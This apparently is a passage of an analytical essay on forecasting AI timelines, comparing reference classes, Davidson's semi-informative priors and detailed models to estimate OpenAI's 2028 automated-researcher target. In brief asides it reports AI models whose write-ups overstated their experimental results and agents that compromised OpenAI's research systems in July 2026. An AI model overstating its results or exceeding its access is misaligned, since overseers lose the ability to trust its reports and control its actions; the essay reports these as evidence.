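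In these studies, some technologies were easier to forecast than others. About 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's predictions on computers and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright argues that computing was easier to forecast because by 1967 it already had steady trends in cost and performance, which forecasters could extend. Simon's predictions of the 1950s were also about computers, but he had no such trend for what programs could do, and most of his predictions failed.

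## Whether AI belongs with these programmes

To apply these records to AI, a forecaster has to decide which group AI belongs to. Only two of the 24 capability promises by leaders, funders and enthusiasts came true on time, but about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication did. A promise of AGI by 2030 from the head of an AI company fits both groups, because it comes from a leader who needs money and it is about computers.

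Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. People usually raise the problem against *frequentists*, who define a probability as the share of cases in a class with a given outcome. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, so a forecaster who calls an estimate a personal judgement still faces the problem.

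The choice of class matters less when there is plenty of data. *The outside view isn't magic* compares the outside view to an ordinary statistical regression. An analyst can enter each project's budget, staff and planned duration, and estimate from the data how much each one matters. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once makes choosing a class less of a problem, but that statistics alone cannot settle the choice for a single case. A database of 16,000 construction projects is large enough for this approach, but AGI will arrive at most once, and the capability claims in the earlier tables concern only about 15 separate outcomes.

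### Different classes, different dates

AI might also belong with the rare events that sped up growth on Earth. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed this class in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) and counted four such events, which were the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By his estimates, the size of animal brains doubled every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the size of the modern economy every 15 years.

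Growth therefore sped up by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month. He thought the next jump might already be overdue, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he suggested human-level machine intelligence as a likely cause.

Hanson got a very different date from another reference class. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He had asked AI researchers how much progress their own specialities had made, and extrapolated. He also compared the boom at the time with earlier AI booms, in which demonstrations had impressed people just as much. Both of his answers could be right, because something other than AI could cause the next jump in growth, but they show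 how much the choice of class can change a forecast, even when the same careful person makes both. Given the progress since 2019, "at least a century" looks much too long.

| Class | Record | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability promises by leaders, funders and enthusiasts | 2 of 24 met on time | Late, if it comes at all |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication | About 80% right | Roughly on time |
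| Hanson's jumps in growth | Four in 600 million years | Perhaps overdue |
| AI booms before the current one | None led to human-level AI | A century or more, in Hanson's view |

### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson expected people to reply that AI was a special case, as investors had said of internet companies in the 1990s. He thought people preferred the inside view partly because it let them show off what they knew.

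Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), though he accepted that the outside view works in some settings. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier work, they said they had finished that one day before the deadline too. Their past work was a good guide because one student essay is much like another. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing balls from the same barrel, and denied that farming and self-improving AI come from the same barrel.

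Yudkowsky called arguments over which class AI belongs to "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed the expected AI transformation with beliefs in a coming new world, and said such beliefs had never come true. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily class AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that nothing would go on as before. He suspected that people first decide what they think and then look for a class that supports it. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that allowed only weak and vague predictions.

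Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views differ in degree. Outside views rely on simple features that have proved useful in many cases, while inside views rely on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted Yudkowsky to examine how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served earlier forecasters.

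This is a good reply, because reasoning about causes can go wrong as easily as choosing a reference class. Yudkowsky predicted that one AI system would improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. So far the leaders have stayed close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability in October 2026, with Google's best model close behind.

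Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", wanted to drop the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed things he had heard people call by that name, such as extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, or feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and thought the rest got undeserved credibility from that method's good reputation. He asked people to instead name the method they were using.

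Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, contains an example of what bothered Kokotajlo. Alexander keeps some probability on dates after 2045, partly to leave room for "the Outside View argument", by which he means that some smart people expect AI to take that long. Kokotajlo would call this deference. Deference may be sensible, but it doesn't use a base rate.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that people misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy" too, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another reviewer still found both terms useful, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder proposal sensible but stood by his own.

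They differ little in practice, since all of them want forecasters to name their reference class and list its cases. By Kokotajlo's standard, Funk and Smith's essay on failed moonshots is an analogy. The count of 66 claims is closer to a true reference class, but he would want a larger sample and cases more like AI.

### How AI compares on the features that mattered

Asking which features helped or hurt earlier programmes, and whether AI has them, is more useful than proposing rival reference classes. People can still choose features to suit their conclusions, but others can at least check each one.

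AI researchers have only some of the principles they need. They know from experience that models improve fairly predictably with more computing power and data, and Sarma and colleagues count these *scaling laws* among the informative inputs to forecasts. But researchers have no theory of how much improvement AGI requires or whether current methods can supply it. Alexander mentions three possible obstacles: there is less training data from the most able people, models may need a better way to keep learning and remembering, and computing power may run short around 2028. AI researchers know much less about what they need than NASA's engineers did in 1961, but more than Markram did.

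AI does much better on having a measure of progress that moves steadily. One such measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives the best result for each year at 50 per cent reliability:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
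| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026, by May | Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The horizon grew eightfold, then tenfold, then ninefold, and had doubled again by the spring of 2026. Over the whole period, it doubled every four or five months on average. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but METR made the measurements.

METR's measure records what AI systems can do, unlike Markram's equally smooth chart of computing power. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

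A high score on a test also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that tests tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for those tests. They gave six models 11 tasks from their own work at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models scored 65 per cent. In an earlier, smaller attempt by one of their colleagues, AI had failed every task. So models are improving quickly even on realistic work, though they are not yet good enough to replace the staff.

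Trials in AI are often much faster and cheaper than laser shots or cancer trials, because a computer can check many programs and proofs automatically. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software projects that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. But training a leading model is slow and expensive, so AI companies can't test their biggest decisions through many quick trials.

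AI has also received large sums of money, whereas fusion did not receive the budgets in its 1976 plan. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Much of the money spent on AI comes from investors, who can lose patience as Congress did. But AI companies also have large revenues from customers, which fusion never had.

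Several companies are working on AI at once, as several worked on COVID-19 vaccines. This reduces the risk of failure less than it seems to, because the AI companies all train large neural networks in similar ways. An obstacle to one would probably be an obstacle to all, as HIV's variability was for vaccine researchers.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI might speed up its own development, which none of the earlier moonshots could do. A fusion reactor, for example, does not design better reactors. Computing had a mild version of this advantage, since engineers have long used computers to design chips, and the result was decades of steady rather than explosive growth.

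Such a loop accelerates if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it increases the research needed for the next improvement. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research 30 per cent faster, but the next doubling takes 40 per cent more research because the easy ideas have gone. Each doubling then takes about 8 per cent longer than the one before (1.4 ÷ 1.3 = 1.08), and progress slows despite AI's help. If each doubling instead makes research 50 per cent faster, the next takes about 7 per cent less time (1.4 ÷ 1.5 = 0.93), and progress accelerates until something else runs short. Nobody has measured either effect well, so most of the evidence is about how much research AI can do now.

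OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its November post *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79 per cent of the time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that they failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

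These figures cover short tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they do not show that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. Researchers may also choose differently as the agents improve. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments should rethink any plan that assumes AGI will arrive late. No company has shown automation on that scale. To make such a share measurable, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

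In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI cautioned that its overall progress was probably slower than such measures suggest. It also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Because OpenAI was judging its own intern, outsiders should wait for a clearer test before they count the goal as met.

Google DeepMind looked for signs that AI was speeding up AI progress and did not find a significant effect. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that its internal capability index had kept rising at the same rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power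 and a larger effort by the organisation.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI now does a lot of the work needed to keep progress on its old trend. An executive also has reasons to sound optimistic in an interview, and the October report has the advantage of giving numbers. FutureSearch notes that DeepMind has not crossed its own safety thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, and estimates a chance of about 30 per cent that the company will report crossing one by late 2027.

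Speeding up one part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but cites an estimate of only 1.7 times for all AI research labour. We should expect a gap of about this size. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half four times as fast, their work as a whole becomes 1.6 times as fast, since 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6. They may also still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

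AI has done worst at research that requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best result gave only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

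*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports a similar outcome from two case studies. Agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. These are tiny samples, and AI's record in mathematics is a reason not to assume that machines can't have new ideas. But mathematicians can check a proof at once, while the value of a research direction may take months to become clear.

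AI is speeding up the work of AI research, but there is little sign yet that progress is much faster than its earlier trend. That could change quickly. A Redwood Research post recently raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30, while admitting that the numbers were unstable. A forecaster who uses only the moonshot record leaves out the possibility of such a speed-up, and will give too little weight to early dates.

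### How far impact lags behind capability

The best-known case for a long delay between capability and impact is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will control how fast AI spreads, and they expect its largest economic effects to take decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

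They distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them, and both from the adoption of those products. Each stage moves at its own pace. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a company then has to turn it into a reliable product, and customers have to reorganise their work around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. It did much worse in practice than in its developer's tests, which gave doctors good reason to be wary of the next such tool.

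Much of the earlier record supports them. Genome medicine had an excellent deliverable, but many of its effects took decades to arrive. Hospitals still train radiologists. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continued struggle to run a business among the year's evidence.

The main reply is that AI could do much of the adapting itself. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory to make good use of electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI system could learn an employer's existing software and procedures, as a new employee does, so the employer would have less to rebuild. Competition would also push firms to use it. Hanson made this point in 2019 when he asked, "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" He was arguing that survey respondents were inconsistent in expecting machines to be able to do nearly everything long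 before most workers lost their jobs, but the question is also fair to ask anyone who expects a lag of many decades.

AI researchers have already shortened the lag they expect between machines that outperform people at every task and the automation of all labour. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for automating all labour moved 48 years earlier, while their date for such machines moved much less.

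Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case in medicine, construction and government, where trials, permits and legal responsibility take time however capable the AI is. The reply to them is stronger for work that a firm does on its own computers. It is strongest in AI research, because the companies that build the models can use them the same day without asking a customer or a regulator. The largest early effect of AI may therefore be on AI itself, which would appear as faster progress in capability long before it appeared in national productivity.

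### What follows for each kind of claim

A promised AI data centre is like other large construction projects, which usually get finished, but late. A promised model is easier to deliver on time, because the company can give the planned name to whatever it has ready. Meeting a model's release date is therefore weak evidence that the company can forecast anything harder.

AI's capabilities on tests, software tasks and proofs belong with computing technologies that improve on steady trends, because progress is measurable and trials need few resources. A forecaster who applied the moonshot record to these capabilities in recent years would have been badly wrong. AGI doesn't fit as well in either class. It would grow out of the same trends, but it has no agreed test and includes the open-ended work at which AI is still weak. The moonshot record should still have some influence on forecasts of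 when AGI will arrive, though much less than it deserved in Simon's day. OpenAI's automated researcher falls between these cases because much of its work, but not all, would be easy to check.

The right comparison for a forecast of AI's impact depends on who has to act. If patients, regulators or large organisations must change what they do, AI belongs with genome medicine and the war on cancer, and the sceptics' base rates apply almost unchanged. The recent revenue forecasts are a better guide when one buyer can decide alone. Transformative AI would need both kinds of change, so its date should be later and more uncertain than AGI's.

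## Methods for adjusting a forecast, with a worked example

A forecaster who has chosen past cases to learn from still has to turn their record into a date or a probability. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different answers. OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good case for comparing them because it has a date, it comes from a company that needs investors, and everyone will soon be able to see how it turned out.

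### What OpenAI promised

Altman announced the date in a livestream on 28 October 2025, along with a nearer goal of an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). He described both as goals and admitted that the company might fail completely.

OpenAI has since described the 2028 goal in several ways, and some versions are much easier to meet than others. The Decoder reported from the livestream that the company wanted a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent research projects. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote only that it might have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" working with its staff. In September it again promised an automated AI researcher, but one under human supervision. Fortune (2026) described this researcher as a system that could set its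 own research questions.

OpenAI could probably claim to have met the June version without much more progress. By OpenAI's own count, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Setting research questions is a much harder test. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. The calculations below use this harder version because it is closer to what the company first announced.

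### Stretching the promised time

The simplest method is to multiply the time promised by a slip ratio from past cases. When OpenAI repeated its target in September 2026, it had 18 months left to meet it. A ratio of 1.5, which matches the first-year result for "AI 2027", moves the date to December 2028. A ratio of 3, the worst in Todd's review of what AI company heads expected, moves it to March 2031.

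The median for all 66 pooled claims, which include panel and survey forecasts as well as promises, is at least 1.3. For the 24 capability promises by leaders, funders and enthusiasts alone, it is at least about 1.9.

| Slip ratio | Counting from September 2026 | Counting from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.3 (all pooled claims) | August 2028 or later | December 2028 or later |
| 1.5 ("AI 2027", first year) | December 2028 | June 2029 |
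| At least 1.9 (promises by leaders, funders and enthusiasts) | July 2029 or later | Mid-2030 or later |
| 3 (AI company heads, worst case) | March 2031 | January 2033 |

The two columns differ by up to 22 months, although OpenAI named the same date both times. This is a weakness of the method, since a company could make its promises look more reliable just by repeating them. If OpenAI repeated its target in February 2028, with one month to go, even a ratio of 3 would add only two months. The October column is fairer, because most of the ratios in the record are measured from the first announcement of a goal.

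Forecasters sometimes apply the same method to their own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 per cent of the pace in "AI 2027", the scenario's final stretch, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. But they did not expect the pace to stay constant. A single ratio can't represent both slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay events further, and AI's help with research, which would bring them forward.

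Stretching a forecast also makes sense only if the promised date reflects how hard the task is, as an engineer's estimate of the time needed to build a road does. It always produces a date, even for a goal that nobody will reach, and 16 of the 24 promises are still unmet.

A probability shows that risk better than a date does. Two of the 24 forecasts came true on time. On this record alone, the rule of succession gives OpenAI a chance of (2 + 1) ÷ (24 + 2), or about 12 per cent, of meeting its target.

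### Starting from years of effort

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Tom Davidson models AGI without using promises as evidence. He imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since received only a yearly update on how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and whether it has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

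The model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession would give AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, 1/*X*. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(*X* + *n*).

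To get the chance over several years, multiply together the chances of failing in each. The chance of failing next year is (*X* + *n* − 1) ÷ (*X* + *n*), the chance of failing the year after is (*X* + *n*) ÷ (*X* + *n* + 1), and so on. Each top line cancels the bottom line before it, which leaves a short formula for success at some point in the next *m* years:

probability = *m* ÷ (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

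Davidson's preferred first-year chance is 1 in 300, and he counts 64 years of failure from 1957 to 2020. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, the formula gives 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2 per cent.

This version of the formula assumes one "virtual success", a setting that controls how firmly the forecaster holds the initial guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the setting with a first-year chance of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, a forecaster with one virtual success lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 200, while a forecaster with ten lowers it only to 1 in 110.

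The first-year chance matters more than anything else in the model, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

| Reference class | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that researchers are working on | At most 9% | Little |
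| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | Least |

The class with the most weight sets a minimum first-year chance of about 1 in 1,000, because Davidson thought that a serious field had at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching such a goal within 50 years. The next class sets a maximum of 1 in 100, because he found only two clear cases of technology transforming society, the farming and industrial revolutions. Other exciting technologies also set a maximum, because giving them all a high chance would mean predicting far more breakthroughs than happen. Mathematical conjectures are relevant if AGI depends on a single deep insight, but Davidson doubted that it does.

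None of these classes is an obvious choice. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as turning lead into gold cheaply. Davidson accepted that other people would have chosen different classes and got different numbers.

The 4 per cent figure is based on treating AI as a typical research field, but AI was growing much faster than most. Davidson allowed for this by counting growth instead of years. If each 4 per cent increase in the number of researchers counts as one trial, a field growing by 11 per cent a year has 2.75 trials a year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8 per cent. If each 20 per cent increase in computing power counts as one trial, the chance rises to 15 per cent. Davidson's central estimate started with 30 per cent of the weight on each of these three ways of counting trials and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. The weighted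 average of 4, 8, 15 and zero is about 8 per cent, which is also his central figure. His full range is 1 to 18 per cent.

To update the simple version to the present, we count 70 years of failure by the end of 2026, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The formula gives 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6 per cent. The estimate has fallen by more than a third since 2020, even though AI has gone from struggling with school mathematics to helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in that time. The person in isolation hears nothing about this progress, so a year of great progress and a year of none count as the same failed trial.

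Davidson acknowledged this omission and expected it to make the model's near-term figures too high, because AI systems at the time were far from AGI. By 2026 the omission probably makes them too low.

An obvious objection to the model is that some research steps have to come before others, so the chance of building AGI was close to zero in 1957 and should rise as researchers complete the steps. Davidson replied by building a second model in which several steps had to happen in order. After a few decades, the two models' estimates of the next year's chance were within a factor of two of each other, because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain and there could be only one.

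In the full report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson says that readers don't have to believe in the trials, which are a convenient way to spread probability over future years. Readers can judge that spread directly. He argues that the result depends mainly on his choice of inputs and that a different formula would change it little.

This is a good defence of the model as a starting point. But it works only for someone who has no idea how close the field is, as Davidson grants, and he tested only a few kinds of step-by-step model. A forecaster in 2026 can watch AI systems do research tasks and has no reason to ignore that evidence.

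Under this model, AI's long history of failure is a weaker reason to expect AGI to be far off than people often assume. Seventy failed years lower a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370. Anyone who gives AGI a very small chance by 2036 needs some other reason, such as a belief that it was always going to take many centuries.

For OpenAI's target, the simple formula gives AGI about a 0.3 per cent chance of arriving between the end of 2026 and the end of March 2028. Counting researchers or computing power would raise this to around 1 per cent. An automated AI researcher would not have to do every kind of mental work, so its chance should be higher than AGI's, but we can't estimate from the model how much higher.

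### Treating the promise as evidence

A promise is also an event that a forecaster can learn from, and Bayes' rule describes how much. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the promise = odds before it × (chance of the promise if success is near ÷ chance of the promise if it is not)

If a forecaster gives OpenAI's target a 10 per cent chance before hearing about the livestream, the odds are 1 to 9. Assume that a company close to success would announce such a date 90 per cent of the time, and a company far from success 30 per cent of the time. The announcement then triples the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25 per cent. If a company far from success would also announce the date 90 per cent of the time, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

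A company's prediction that AGI is near should probably change a forecast little, because companies want investors and talented staff whether or not they are close to success, and early dates help to attract both. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The three predictions are not independent evidence, because the companies compete for the same money and follow the same research. If each prediction independently tripled the odds, together they would raise a 10 per cent chance to 75 per cent, but if the second and third added nothing to the first, the chance would rise only to 25 per cent.

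Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of treating a promise of early success as evidence against it. If Altman would have named an early date in any case, his announcement is a reason to return to the original 10 per cent, not to go below it. A promise is evidence of a late date only if leaders are more likely to make it when success is far away. A company close to success might keep quiet to avoid alarming regulators, while one in trouble might talk up its prospects. But sceptics would need evidence that AI companies behave this way, which a list of broken promises does not provide.

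The record of 66 claims also cannot supply the two probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, because it includes only people who made claims. To learn how often leaders make promises when success is near, a forecaster would also need cases in which leaders were close and said nothing, such as the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from the public until the bomb had been dropped. People therefore have to guess the probabilities, and an optimist and a sceptic will guess differently.

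Even so, rough guesses are enough to show how little an announcement should change a forecast. To raise Davidson's 0.3 per cent to even odds, the livestream would have to be about 300 times as likely if success was near as if it was not, and no speech is evidence that strong. OpenAI's announcement that it had met its "intern" goal on time is not much stronger evidence, since the company judged the result itself.

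Detailed measurements are better evidence because they can reveal poor performance. OpenAI defined its intern as a system for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months. An intern that needs this much help can still be useful, but a researcher who sets the questions should need it less often. The figure therefore counts against the target being close, although the rapid rise in the agents' success rates counts in its favour.

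### Weighing a base rate against a detailed model

Measurements like these go into detailed models of AI progress, and a forecaster has to decide how far to trust such a model over the base rate. The boldest recent example is the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

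Their main evidence is a report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and used several methods to work out what should follow:

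| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so they are not independent. The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported little change in August. The large shift to 2027 came less than three months later.

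Before that shift, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer below 4 per cent. A surprise like that is a reason to trust the model less, but not to move its dates later, since the model had underestimated the pace of progress.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic may owe much of its acceleration to extra computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the usual growth in that computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI gave no more help than before. A company whose researchers are becoming more productive also has strong reason to give them more computing power, so the two increases probably happen together.

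Tadepalli also doubts the staff's own estimates. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic staff reported how much AI sped up their work, and the reported speed-up reached 12 times in October. Tadepalli calculates that even if the speed-up were 7 times, Anthropic should rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a more careful question, and the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

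The objection about computing power seems stronger than the comparison with OpenAI. GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the survey question measured only what newer models had added to it. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. But the AI Futures dates could be too early even if the true speed-up is above 1.3.

Tadepalli also points out that METR's report is about AI research, and a system that excels there might still lack the data to learn other kinds of work. This is a reason to doubt the forecast for AGI, which covers virtually all tasks, more than OpenAI's target for AI researchers.

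Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position on the same evidence in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028.

A forecaster can combine the two approaches with a weighted average. The moonshot record gives OpenAI's target a chance of about 12 per cent. All 24 cases behind that figure were promises, so it already takes the announcement into account, and applying Bayes' rule to the livestream would count the announcement twice. The detailed forecast's "probably in 2027" suggests something like 60 per cent by March 2028. With equal weights, the average is 36 per cent.

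In a method from Davidson's report for setting the weights, each rule starts with a weight that reflects how plausible it seems, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what happened. If two rules start with equal weight, and one assigned a 50 per cent chance to the actual outcome while the other assigned 25 per cent, the first ends up with two-thirds of the weight.

Nobody can do this precisely here, because the moonshot record and the AI Futures model don't contain predictions about the same events. Recent evidence still favours the detailed model, because many AI capabilities arrived earlier than forecasters expected, while the forecast in "AI 2027" was only somewhat too fast.

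The source's track record also deserves some weight, but OpenAI's is short and mixed. It met its intern goal on time by its own measurements, while Altman's forecast that agents would change what companies produce in 2025 was too early. This record doesn't justify a large adjustment to the forecast in either direction.

With two-thirds of the weight on the detailed forecast, the chance of meeting the target is 44 per cent. If Tadepalli's objections lower the detailed forecast from 60 to 30 per cent, the chance falls to 24 per cent. An estimate between the two, about one in three, seems reasonable. It could be a little higher because OpenAI's researcher does not have to be superhuman. It could also be lower, because the AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown and OpenAI has already slowed down once. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement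 learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

### Which choice moves the answer most

The table shows how much each choice changes the chance that OpenAI meets its target. It leaves out the slip ratio, which gives a date instead of a probability.

| Choice | Low answer | High answer |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's first-year chance: 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
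| The announcement, from a 10% start: no effect, or triples the odds | 10% | 25% |
| The moonshot record: 24 promises, or all 35 capability claims | 12% | 32% |
| The detailed forecast: no weight, or all the weight | 12% | 60% |

The weight given to the detailed forecast matters most. Changing the slip ratio from 1.3 to 1.9 moves the forecast date by less than a year, counting from September 2026. Whether one believes that AI is already speeding up AI research makes a much larger difference.

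Only the wording of the target could matter more. If AI is doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff in March 2028, the company could announce success, while a forecaster who had expected a system that chooses its own research questions could record a failure. Anyone who bets on the target should agree on the wording first.

The weight on the detailed forecast will also be the easiest to revise, because that forecast's dates come first. Suppose it puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 55 per cent, while the moonshot record implies 5 per cent. If none has appeared by then, a forecaster who began with two-thirds of the weight on the detailed forecast should lower that weight to just under half.
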